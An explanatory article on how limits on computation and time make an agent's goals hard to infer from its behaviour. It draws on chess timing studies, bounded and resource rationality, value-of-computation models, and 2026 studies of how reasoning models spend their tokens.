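# How computation and time budgets shape the apparent goals of learned agents

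## Goals, behaviour and limits on thinking

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal, a chess program or a language model that operates software. Observers usually infer an agent's goals from its actions. This inference becomes unreliable when the agent has little time or computing power, because the best action it can find may be far from what its goal calls for, and it may seem to want something else. Economists and psychologists have studied such limits on thinking since the 1950s. The problem is harder in AI because a trained network acquires its goals by learning, and nobody can simply look them up.

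A chess player with five seconds left might capture an undefended pawn. With five minutes left in the same position, she leaves the pawn alone because she has time to see that capturing it lets her opponent trap her queen four moves later. She wants to win the game in both cases, but an observer might conclude that she likes winning material after seeing only the hurried game, or that she is cautious after seeing only the slow one.

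Real games show the same pattern. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) used a chess engine to measure how much worse human moves were than the best move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The average loss was 60 centipawns when players had more than half their time left and 136 when they had less than 5%. Some of that rise could come from the positions, since players tend to run short of time late in the game. So Dziwniel and Lu trained a network to imitate human moves from the board and the clock, took 183,426 positions in which the human had been in time trouble, and changed only the timing information the network received. The network blundered in 11.4% of positions when given the true clock, close to the humans' 11.6%, and in 9.0% when given a clock showing plenty of time. On identical boards, the clock accounts for about a fifth of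 the network's blunders. Because the network learned from ordinary games, in which nobody assigned the clocks at random, this is good evidence about how time affects people but not an experiment on them.

The difficulty of a position can matter more than the time a player has left. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that weak chess players with 5 to 8 seconds left made fewer blunders than much stronger players with 42 to 58 seconds left when the weak players faced less dangerous positions. An observer who wants to infer a goal from a move needs to know how hard the move was to find.

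### Agents, planners and budgets

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer science. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian described an agent purely by what it perceives and does, leaving open whether it thinks at all. The rule that links perceptions to actions is the agent's *policy*. A *reward function*, which economists call a utility function, assigns a number to each situation or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. An agent's *objective*, or goal, is what its decision process works to bring about, and researchers usually write it as a reward or utility function.

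The reward function that engineers use to train or grade an agent need not match the agent's own objective. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent may not represent it at all. What a trained agent's decision process works towards is a separate question.

The *planner* is the procedure that turns a goal and a situation into actions. The *budget* is the computation or time the agent may use before it must act, such as seconds on a clock or the number of moves it can look ahead. If *s* is the situation, *R* the goal, *b* the budget and *P* the planner, the action is

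$$a = P(s, R, b).$$

In the chess example, *s*, *R* and *P* stay fixed while *b* changes, and *a* changes with it. The *apparent goal* is the goal an observer would attribute to the agent from its behaviour alone. An observer who assumes the agent plans perfectly will interpret every mistake as a preference. Allowing for random slips helps a little, and the widely used Boltzmann model does this by making better actions exponentially more likely. But the pawn capture isn't a random slip, because a player who looks only one move ahead sees a free pawn and takes it every time.

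An agent's time budget also differs from the time it spends. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves from professional games, comparing moves by the same player in the same game. In the slowest format, the chance of playing the engine's best move was 0.08 percentage points higher for each additional minute on the clock and 1.8 points lower for each additional minute spent on the move, after allowing for several measures of how hard the position was. Longer thought probably went with worse moves because players think longest when they find a position confusing, and the extra thought only partly makes up for the confusion. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, elite players made the fewest blunders on their fast moves overall, but blundered more when the clock forced them to move fast. Russek,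 Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) argue in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that players who choose when to stop appear to respond to the value of computation, which is the expected gain from one more step of thought minus what is lost by taking it.

Researchers can directly adjust a language model's computation budget. The model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. A *reasoning model* writes out its working before it answers. Each token of the working becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can build on intermediate results or correct them. Longer working therefore puts more computation behind the answer without changing the network. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the working usually takes between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI's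 customers can choose an effort level and cap the total number of tokens, though a model that reaches the cap may stop before it gives any answer.

Researchers often use a blunter method called budget forcing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how they insert the marker that ends the reasoning once the model reaches a limit, or suppress that marker and append the word "Wait" to keep the model going. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that answers generally improve as the budget grows. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide for users of its Claude models, describes the effort level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still thinks about a hard problem, but less than it would at higher effort. The *reasoning length*, meaning the number of tokens the model writes before answering, can therefore differ from the budget.

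### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

Mid-twentieth-century economists modelled people as having stable preferences and unlimited skill at calculation, and as choosing the best of all their options. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed treating limits on calculation as part of the problem of choice, much as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. The term "bounded rationality" appeared two years later in a book of his papers, according to Competition Policy International.

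Simon's limited agent sets an aspiration level, a line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and looks for an option above it. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, accepting $16,000 can be sensible, even though $25,000 would be better. An observer might well think that the seller did not care about the other $9,000. Looking only for a satisfactory option can also greatly reduce the effort of searching. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each side. By searching only for clearly winning positions, Simon cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

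This describes how a limited agent might behave, but it gives no general standard for how well an agent uses what it has. One candidate is to choose the best sequence of thoughts for each decision, counting the cost of thinking. The trouble is that choosing the best thoughts also takes thought, and is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoided the regress by comparing whole programs. For a machine *M*, a set of programs *L<sub>M</sub>* that can run on it and a set of environments *E*, the bounded-optimal program is

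$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E),$$

where *V* is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs the program. Delay counts, because the world moves on while the program runs. A chess program that always finds the perfect move, but needs 10⁵⁰ times too long to do it, scores badly under this definition because it loses on time.

Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a known deadline, an optimal program is the best single procedure that finishes in time. One of their examples has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield results of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The optimal choice is therefore the 2-second procedure for a deadline of 3 seconds, the 5-second procedure for 6 seconds, and the 7-second procedure for 8 seconds, even though the utility function is the same in all three cases. A faster machine could also change the choice.

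Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, brought this idea into psychology. A *resource-rational* agent makes the best use of limited computation, with the cost of thinking counted. In words: choose the procedure with the highest expected utility of the result, minus the expected cost of the thinking. In symbols,

$$h^{\star} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \Big).$$

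Here *H<sub>B</sub>* is the set of procedures that brain *B* can carry out, and *u* is the person's utility function. Procedure *h* takes time *t<sub>h</sub>* and uses mental resources ρ, and λ is the value per unit of time of using those resources elsewhere.

To apply the formula, suppose a quick glance at the board takes 2 seconds and gives the chess player a 50% chance of winning, while careful calculation takes 40 seconds and gives her 60%. Early in the game, each second might be worth 0.1 percentage points. The glance then nets 49.8 points and the calculation 56, so she should calculate. With a minute left, each second might be worth a full point. The glance then nets 48 points and the calculation 20, so she should rely on the glance, even though her utility function has not changed.

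Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have mostly equipped people with simple rules that work well enough, so people don't have to solve this equation in their heads, which would itself take a lot of computation. They also consider it too early to know how resource-rational people are, and recommend the formula mainly as a way to turn assumptions about goals and limits into models that experiments can test. This caution is sensible because no one can directly observe the utility in the formula or the amount subtracted for thinking, and a wrong guess about one can offset a wrong guess about the other.

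### Hiding a goal and changing it

The limits discussed so far act on an agent whose goal is already fixed. Eric Horvitz gave an early example in his 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*. He imagined a computer that must estimate the probability of a condition in an intensive-care patient who is having trouble breathing. It can use a method that improves its estimate quickly at first and then slows down, or one that takes longer to become useful but ends up more precise. The precise method is worth more when delay does little harm, but the quick method is worth more when the patient's oxygen starts to fall. Horvitz changed only the harm caused by delay and kept the value of a correct treatment the same. His curves are illustrations, not measurements. The computer's goal is the same in both cases, though an observer might think it had stopped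 caring about precision.

A limit on thinking can also apply while the agent is still learning, and it may then change which goal the agent learns. For example, a chess beginner who plays only one-minute games will face opponents who rarely have time to punish a greedy capture. Taking pawns wins her games, so she may come to value pawns for their own sake. If she does, she will use the extra time in an hour-long game to find better ways to win pawns.

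A substitute goal might take hold because it may work better than the real one for an agent that cannot plan far. Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, simulated agents running a farm for 20 rounds. The agents had to bring five quantities close to zero, and could plan only one round ahead. One quantity, crowding, would grow exponentially if left alone. Agents that pursued the real goal directly scored 0.069 on average. Agents that first had to bring crowding to zero and a second quantity, space worms, to four scored 0.696, even though four was not the final target for space worms. The substitute helped because it directed short-sighted agents to the problem that would otherwise ruin them later. The researchers computed the subgoal and gave it to the agents, which returned to the real goal afterwards, so the simulation shows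 only that a limited agent can benefit from a different goal. It does not show whether training would find such a goal or whether the agent would keep it.

A limit on a language model's thinking can be part of its training reward. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) gives a standard form in which the reward is accuracy minus λ times a penalty that depends on output length (this λ is unrelated to the one above). A long correct answer then earns less than a short one. A model trained this way might keep favouring short working even when a user would gladly accept more.

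In principle, giving an agent a larger budget can show whether the limit hid its goal or training changed it. If the limit only hid the goal, the agent's behaviour should move towards its objective as the budget grows, whereas an agent whose goal has changed should use the extra thought to pursue the substitute, as the pawn-lover does with her hour. In practice, an agent may be unable to use the extra budget. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that training under a fixed token budget raises accuracy within that budget but reduces the gains from longer thinking. A model trained this way could keep making the same mistakes when given much more time, even if it never learned a different goal.

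## How a limited agent decides when to stop thinking

A chess player with five minutes on her clock must decide how much of that time to use on the next move. Deciding what to think about and when to stop is called *metareasoning*. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each step of thought as an action, which an agent should take only if it expects the improvement in its final choice to outweigh the time and computation used. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea back to 1968, when J. E. Matheson applied the economics of information to computation and I. J. Good independently suggested using it to control search in chess. Russell and Wefald added a model of what each computation might reveal, and used it in a program that played Othello.

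### The value of a computation

Thinking about a chess position does nothing to the board, so it pays only if it might change the move. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of computation. For a computation *e* and an agent with beliefs *b*,

$$\text{VOC}(e,b) = \text{expected improvement in the decision} - \text{expected cost of thinking}.$$

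Both terms include any further thinking the agent would sensibly do after *e*. The agent keeps choosing the computation with the highest value. When none has a positive value, it stops and takes the action that looks best so far.

Suppose that option A pays 5 and option B pays 8 or 0 with equal chance. B pays 4 on average, so an agent that doesn't think takes A and gets 5. One computation would reveal what B pays. Half the time the agent would learn that B pays 8 and take it, and otherwise it would keep A. Its expected payoff would be

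$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 = 6.5.$$

The computation improves the decision by 1.5. If the penalty for running it is 1, its net value is 0.5 and the agent should run it. If the penalty is 2, the net value is −0.5 and the agent should take A immediately.

An agent that would have 2 subtracted from its reward for computing B's value therefore takes A every time, even when B is worth 8. An observer who knows B's value and assumes the agent does too will conclude that the agent prefers 5 to 8. In fact the agent prefers 8, and would take B whenever it was worth 8 if the computation subtracted only 1.

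The apparent preference also depends on the stakes. If every payoff is ten times larger and the computation still costs 2, looking at B raises the expected payoff by 15, so the agent looks. If instead only A's payoff changes, to 2, the best choice without looking is B. Looking would let the agent switch to A when B pays nothing, but that raises the expected payoff by only 1, which is less than the cost of 2. The agent therefore takes B every time, even when B pays nothing. An agent can look timid in one case and reckless in another without any change in its utility function.

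The agent in this example knows the odds for B, so it can calculate the value of looking before it looks. Most agents have to estimate that value. Horvitz built a program called Protos that tracks its own progress on a problem to find the best moment to stop and act. In his dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, he reports that an agent can do better by using part of its reasoning budget to decide how to solve the problem.

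### Thinking as a series of decisions

One computation settled everything in the A/B example. Usually an agent learns a little from each step and must decide again whether to continue. Hay and colleagues write this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. Here the state *s* is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. In each state the agent can run another computation at cost *c*, or stop and take the option with the highest expected payoff. If μ<sub>i</sub>(*s*) is the expected payoff of option *i* given those results, and the agent stops after *N* computations in state *S<sub>N</sub>*, it should maximise

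$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\big].$$

A deadline fits into the same model if the state also records how much time has passed.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best strategy uses, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by *c*. In the A/B example, perfect information is worth 1.5. If the agent could learn about B only through rough simulations that each reduce its payoff by *c* = 0.1, it should run at most 15 on average.

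A single decision can take far longer than average. In one example, an option succeeds half the time and its rival succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. If simulating the rival takes little computation and the results keep cancelling out, the agent remains as uncertain as when it started. It then has the same reason to continue, because it cannot recover the computation it has already used. It can end up using more computation than the decision was worth. Long deliberation is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent cares about the result.

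Russell and Wefald avoided working out the best strategy in full by using a shortcut, usually called the myopic rule, in which the agent assumes it can do at most one more computation. This can fail badly when it takes two computations to change the agent's choice. Suppose A is still worth 5, but B is now worth 9 if two independent conditions both hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition holds half the time, and each check subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If the first check succeeds, B's expected value rises only to 4.5, so the agent would still choose A. The myopic rule therefore assigns no benefit to the first check, and the agent never makes it. An agent prepared to make both checks would expect a total of 6 before subtracting for the checks. It needs the second check only half the time, so the checks subtract 0.3 on average. That leaves an expected total of 5.7, which is 0.7 more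 than it would get by simply choosing A.

The hurried chess player from the previous section faces a similar problem. Looking one move further ahead may not change her view of the pawn capture if the trap appears only after four moves. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule recommends thinking, thinking is also part of the best strategy, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. An agent that uses it may therefore appear to prefer A even when thinking takes little time or computation.

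Limited thought can also make preferences look inconsistent. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between two options. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. Finding out the value of either option reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. With only these two options, the agent should examine option 1 first and take it without looking further if it is worth 1.5. If a third option with a known value of 0.9 is added, their formula implies that the agent should examine option 2 first and take it if it is worth 1.75.

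Suppose option 1 is actually worth 1.5 and option 2 is worth 1.75. Adding the third option makes the agent switch from option 1 to option 2, even though it never takes the third. The agent's preferences are stable, and the new option has changed only what was worth examining, although economists usually regard such a switch as a sign of unstable preferences.

Hay and colleagues applied these ideas to a Go program. Their version estimated how much the next simulated game could improve its move, stopped when the estimate fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations allotted to each move, it won 64% of its games against the program's usual search method.

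### How closely people follow the rule

Testing whether people plan like this is difficult because their actions reveal little about their thoughts. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, illustrate the problem with a task that has only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion ways of planning one. They made planning observable by having people do it with mouse clicks. Participants guided a cartoon spider through a web in three moves, and each location they visited added or subtracted 5 or 10 points. To see a location's points, they had to click on it, then wait three seconds before clicking again. They could stop clicking and move the spider at any time, and they earned one cent for every two points.

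The researchers then calculated the best clicking strategy for different penalties per click, using the kind of decision process that Hay and colleagues describe. Above a penalty of 3.75 points, the best strategy is not to click at all. Someone who hated waiting that much would move the spider blindly and might seem not to care about points.

The 95 participants in the first experiment planned well. On average they scored 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They chose a location on the most promising route 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. Like the best strategy, they tended to stop once one route was clearly ahead of the next best, although the size of the lead affected them less than it should have. The optimal model best fit the behavior of 45 participants, and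 a simpler rule of always exploring the most promising route best fit that of 41.

A second experiment tested whether 298 people would change their approach when the web changed. When the large gains and losses came at the start of each route, the best strategy was to compare the first steps of several routes, and when they came at the end, it was better to follow one route all the way before looking at another. Participants adjusted in both cases, and clicked past small early losses to find large rewards later. People often neglect distant consequences in everyday life, and Callaway and colleagues suggest that their participants did better because they had practised with immediate feedback. Some apparent short-sightedness may therefore come from not having learned where to look.

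The participants also worked forwards from the start more often than the optimal model predicted. In a third experiment, they could click on any location in any order. When rewards were spread evenly across the web, they worked forwards on 92.4% of clicks, compared with 75.5% for the model. This did little harm to their performance, since a strategy that only works forwards does almost as well. Participants showed the same habit in a fourth experiment, where they planned a road trip by typing the names of cities to see hotel prices. The optimal model predicted behaviour better than combinations of known rules of thumb in seven of the study's eight environments.

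This is good evidence that people can ration their planning sensibly in small problems after some practice. It is weaker evidence about planning in the head, because the screen kept every number visible and participants didn't have to remember them. The researchers also estimated the model's penalty for each click from the clicks themselves, which makes it somewhat easier for the model to fit the data, although they tested its predictions on choices they had held back. According to *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, it is still unclear how people tackle problems too complex to search exhaustively.

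In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Isaac Davis, a psychologist at Yale, objects to the common practice of modeling a limited agent by working out the ideal solution for an agent with unlimited resources and then asking how the limited agent would approximate it. He points out that for many problems even an approximate answer takes too much computation. Where an approximation is feasible, a rule of thumb that does not approximate the ideal can still do better with the same resources.

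An agent can also save effort by representing the problem differently. Davis uses the example of predicting where a shopper in a mall will walk next. An observer could reason about what the shopper wants and how they would plan to get it. The observer could use less computation by learning which step people usually take after a given sequence of steps. This shortcut works well in a familiar mall but fails in an airport, where knowing that the shopper likes hamburgers would still help.

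Davis's argument gives a reason not to assume that a limited agent is doing a rougher version of the ideal calculation. An agent that has learned which step usually comes next may give the same answer after ten seconds as after one, so extra time won't necessarily bring its behaviour closer to its goal. The argument doesn't undermine Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality, which also covers programs that never approximate the ideal.

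### How language models spend their tokens

Reasoning models are easier to observe than people because researchers can read their written steps and count the tokens. Several 2026 studies examine whether the models use tokens where they help most. The results are mixed, and none of the studies tested the leading closed models.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026), which tested four DeepSeek and Qwen3 models on 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle had 3 to 16 variables, a set of trials, and a logical rule that determined the outcome from two of the variables. The model had to find that pair. It could test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that each trial ruled out. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and moved towards elimination as the number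 grew.

The models made this switch less often when elimination was less useful. If the outcome requires both variables to be on, one positive trial rules out every pair in which either was off. If it requires exactly one to be on, each trial rules out far fewer pairs. On puzzles with this second rule, the DeepSeek models used elimination less than on the others, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all. The models also wrote more when there were more variables and trials.

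Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had become resource-rational without any explicit reward for saving computation. Their evidence doesn't show that the models weighed computation against its benefits, because they didn't penalize the models for using tokens or measure how much computation the other method would have needed on the same puzzle. A fixed procedure would also write more on a larger puzzle because there is more to check. The number of pairs and trials explained only a modest part of the variation in method (pseudo-R² = 0.16). The study does show that the models change their approach with the structure of a problem, which is necessary but not sufficient for rationing thought well.

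An agent can work longer on harder problems and still be bad at deciding when to give up. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with six open-weight reasoning models on the same problems. On a set of 400 visual puzzles, the models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, though only weakly (correlations of 0.16 to 0.30). But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people had spent about 27% longer on those that succeeded, while the models, taken together, had written more on those that failed.

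Wang's explanation is that people tend to abandon attempts that aren't making progress. The records of their edits partly support this. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter involved a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter 79, so some people gave up early while others kept working without success. The models' failed attempts contained more hedging on the visual puzzles, and more repetition on a test of relational reasoning, even after Wang adjusted for length. The repetition suggests that some of the extra tokens achieved little.

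The pattern held on a test of intuitive reasoning but was less clear on the relational test. There, when Wang analysed people and models separately, both took longer on successful attempts. When Wang analysed them jointly on the problems they shared, the models again took longer on failed attempts, but each model had made only five to eight errors.

Wang compared different models on the same problem, with one attempt per model, so a problem that was unusually hard for one model could have made it both write more and fail. Even an agent that always stopped at the best time would sometimes think for a long time and still get the answer wrong, as it would when the simulations in Hay and colleagues' example keep cancelling out. Wang's results show that people and models distribute their effort differently, but they don't establish how much of the models' effort is wasted.

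In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, because they knew what each question was worth. They gave seven models mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions, showed them how many points each question carried, and set one token limit for the whole exam. The models could answer in any order and skip questions. They mostly started at the top and worked down, whereas a sensible candidate would look for questions that offer many points for little work.

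| Average result | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of tokens spent with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Correlation of tokens spent with difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Correlation of tokens spent with points on offer | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Score compared with an equal split of tokens | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

The models concentrated more on the early questions as the exams got longer. The five smaller models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams and 40% in the long ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, one of the two stronger models, reached only 23% of the questions in the long exams.

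The models also chose the wrong questions. To estimate how many tokens each model needed for each question, Fan and colleagues let it try the question alone with a much larger limit. They then ranked the questions by points per token. In the 10-question exams, the models' choices matched this ranking no better than chance. The models spent 32% of their tokens on questions they got wrong even with the larger limit. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still largely followed the printed order, and scored on average 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

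Telling the models to plan how to use their budget helped them reach more questions. The five smaller models' coverage of the 20-question exams rose from 40% to 54%, but their effort on a question still depended very little on how many points it was worth. In the equal-split condition, the models answered each question in a separate prompt, which also removed distraction from the other questions, so differences from that condition may not come only from how the budget was divided. The weak link between points and effort doesn't depend on that comparison. It also appeared when four of the models predicted the output of short computer programs, where they worked in almost exactly the printed order.

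### When more thinking makes the choice worse

In the classical theory, thinking can waste resources but can't make the decision worse on average, because the agent is free to ignore what it finds. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fails for many language-model agents. These agents often use extra computation to try out or compare possible actions, then carry out whichever one the procedure selects. The same model both proposes the actions and judges them, so no independent check can reject a bad result.

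The A/B example shows how this can hurt. Suppose the computation now gives the right answer about B only 60% of the time. An ideal agent told that B pays 8 would put B's expected payoff at 4.8, and would still take A for 5. An agent that has to follow the report would take B whenever it says 8. That agent's expected payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6\times 8 + 0.4\times 5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6\times 5 + 0.4\times 0) = 4.9.$$

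It does slightly worse than if it had never run the computation, even if the computation was free.

Li and colleagues tested three small open models in six environments, including web shopping, fact checking and programming. In Plancraft, a planning environment, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 29.8% of tasks with no extra computation and 16.3% with a method that spent a fixed token budget. The researchers' own method, which learns from experience when extra computation helps, reached only 23.3%. But on one question-answering task, using extra computation at every step raised the same model's score from about 49% to 97%.

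Li and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty, a natural signal for when to think more, did not reliably predict whether extra computation would help. They measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. On the fact-checking task, greater uncertainty went with more benefit for Llama-3.1 (correlation 0.43) and less for Phi-3.5 (−0.16). Their explanation is that a model may be uncertain because it has several good options, which further thought can compare, or because it lacks the information it needs, in which case further thought has a poor basis.

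A test of this explanation varied the evidence available in the question-answering task. Supplying the relevant evidence raised the correlation between uncertainty and benefit from −0.04 to 0.31, as expected. Restricting the evidence should have lowered the correlation, but it rose to 0.12. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, though the measured losses from extra computation don't depend on it.

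### Reading goals from effort

If an agent rations its thought well, an observer can learn something about its goals from what it thinks about. Suppose the observer sees an agent give up 2 units of reward to work out what option B yields, when option A still yields 5. If the agent is resource-rational and knows the odds, the computation must be worth at least 2 to it, so it must value B's good outcome at 9 or more. If the agent instead values that outcome at 8 and doesn't know when to stop thinking, the observer has overestimated how much it wants B.

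The exam results show how this could go wrong with a real model. Suppose a model spends most of its tokens on a difficult first question worth 1 point and never reaches an easy last question worth 15. An observer who assumes that the model rations its tokens well might conclude that it cares more about the first question, or that it doesn't care about points. Fan and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that the model spent more tokens on the first question because it came first. Training can also shape how much a model writes, for instance if developers train it with a fixed token budget. An observer who can assume a different penalty for thinking in each case can explain almost any pattern of effort as rational.

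The assumption is safer for people doing tasks like those of Callaway and colleagues, where researchers have checked it against known payoffs. Anyone who wants to rely on it for a language model should first run the same kind of check, changing only what each part of a task is worth and seeing whether the model's effort shifts to match. Assigning budgets at random would test it further. The check should use the model in question and a similar task, since Li and colleagues found that the same sign of uncertainty can mean more thought will help one model and harm another.

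## Impatience and caution that come from noisy estimates

Someone who takes $50 today over $100 next year seems impatient, and someone who takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 seems cautious. Either person might be unsure what the larger payoff is worth, though economists usually treat both choices as evidence of what the person wants. In most of the examples so far, an agent that examined an option learned its exact value. Real thinking tends to produce rough estimates, and an agent that handles rough estimates sensibly can look impatient or cautious when it is neither.

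### A patient agent that appears to discount the future

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes a driver who sees a pothole far ahead. Steering around it now would lower her utility by 2, and hitting it would lower her utility by 4. Most potholes are small, and hitting one lowers utility by 1 on average. She sees this one so poorly that her estimate gives only a tenth of the weight to what she sees and the rest to that average. On average, a driver in her position estimates the loss at 1.3, which is less than 2, so she stays on course and hits the pothole. She does this because she underestimates the damage, not because she doesn't care about damage a few seconds away.

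Their general model has the same parts. The agent cares equally about payoffs at every date. To judge a payoff *u* that will arrive after a delay *t*, it imagines the payoff and gets a signal *s*, which equals *u* plus a random error. The error is zero on average, but its variance grows with the delay and equals *Nt*. The agent also knows from experience that payoffs of this kind have mean μ and variance *V*. If the errors and the payoffs both follow bell curves, the agent's best estimate is

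$$\hat{u} = \mu + D(t)\,(s - \mu), \qquad D(t) = \frac{V}{V + Nt} = \frac{1}{1 + at}, \qquad a = \frac{N}{V}.$$

The agent adjusts its signal towards the mean, and adjusts it more when the delay is longer. If the mean is zero, the average estimate is the true payoff times *D(t)*, a weight that falls with delay. Economists use the same kind of weight to model impatience and call it a discount function. Here the weight reflects only how noisy the agent's estimates are.

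Suppose *a* = 0.1 and a payoff of 100 will arrive at *t* = 10. Then *D* = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the agent values the payoff at 50 on average. If its signal is 120, it settles on 60, and if the signal is 80, it settles on 40. Halving the signal makes sense even though the payoff is 100, because the agent sees only the signal. Most payoffs of this kind are closer to zero, so a signal of 100 is more likely to overstate the payoff than to understate it. Over many payoffs, an agent that took its signals at face value would do worse.

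The weight 1/(1 + *at*) falls fast at first and then slowly, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting, which can make choices reverse over time. Offered 60 now or 100 at *t* = 10, the agent values the second option at 50 on average and usually takes the 60. If both payoffs are ten steps further away, it values them at 30 and 33 on average and chooses the 100 slightly more often than the 60. When the 60 becomes available immediately, it tends to take that instead. Economists often interpret such reversals as weak self-control. Gabaix and Laibson's agent reverses because it can judge a payoff better when the payoff is near, and it would see no point in paying to restrict its later choices. An observer couldn't conclude much from that refusal, though, because people who don't realise they have poor self-control won't pay for restrictions either.

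More data of the same kind wouldn't help the observer. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who assumes that the agent discounts the future and who fits a standard model of noisy choice to its decisions. They prove that this scientist will estimate the discount function to be exactly *D(t)*, and that the fitted model will predict the agent's choice probabilities perfectly.

The two explanations can predict different behaviour when the mean isn't zero, because an impatient agent shrinks distant payoffs towards zero and a noisy one shrinks them towards the average. In another of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, the mean is 1 and *a* is again 0.1. The noisy agent values a payoff of ½ more highly the further away it is. It correctly values an immediate harm of −1 at −1, but values the same harm at zero on average when it is ten steps away. Beyond ten steps the average value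 is above zero, so the agent would tend to choose the harm over nothing. An impatient agent that saw the harm clearly might not care much about it, but would never prefer it to nothing.

### Why more computation can look like more patience

Gabaix and Laibson point out that an agent can reduce the noise by imagining the payoff several times and averaging. With *n* independent simulations, the variance of the error falls to *Nt*/*n*. They use this to explain why more intelligent people might seem more patient. The same step gives a prediction about budgets, which is a derivation from their model and not a result they report:

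$$D_n(t) = \frac{1}{1 + at/n}.$$

Ten simulations cut *a* from 0.1 to an effective 0.01, so the agent values the payoff of 100 at *t* = 10 at about 91 on average. If the payoffs it has met have a standard deviation of 100, and it can take 60 immediately instead of waiting, it takes the 60 about 58% of the time with one simulation and about 14% with ten. An observer who didn't know about the extra computation might think the agent had learned to value the future.

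An agent can also neglect the future because its search stops at a fixed depth. The table compares this limit with noisy estimation for a payoff of 100, using the noisy agent's average estimate. The searching agent estimates payoffs within its depth perfectly and counts anything further away as zero.

| Delay | One noisy simulation | Ten noisy simulations | Search to depth 8 | Search to depth 16 |
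|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 67 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 33 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

The noisy agent's interest in a payoff fades gradually with delay, while the searching agent's stops suddenly. The hurried chess player who takes a pawn because she can't see the trap four moves later is more like the searching agent. She needs to look further ahead, so repeating the same short search more carefully wouldn't help. An observer who tests only one delay can't tell whether noise or search depth is limiting an agent, and either could be limiting a game-playing network that becomes less greedy with more time. Many programs also blur the distinction by estimating the value of the last position they reach, which roughly accounts for what comes after it.

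The gain from averaging depends heavily on the errors being independent. If an agent imagines the future ten times using the same mistaken assumptions, its errors will tend to be similar. If any two of its errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten simulations raise the average value it assigns to the payoff from 50 to only about 65, and no number of simulations can raise it above 67. An agent that still undervalues distant payoffs after much thought may therefore be patient but making consistent errors about the future.

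Some evidence suggests that people behave as the model predicts. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people divided a task between the present and a later date. Those who had to wait an hour before deciding chose more patiently. Other experiments found more discounting in people whose attention was occupied. Monkeys making abstract choices on a computer act as if they discount rewards by 10% per second, but show very little discounting when the task resembles foraging.

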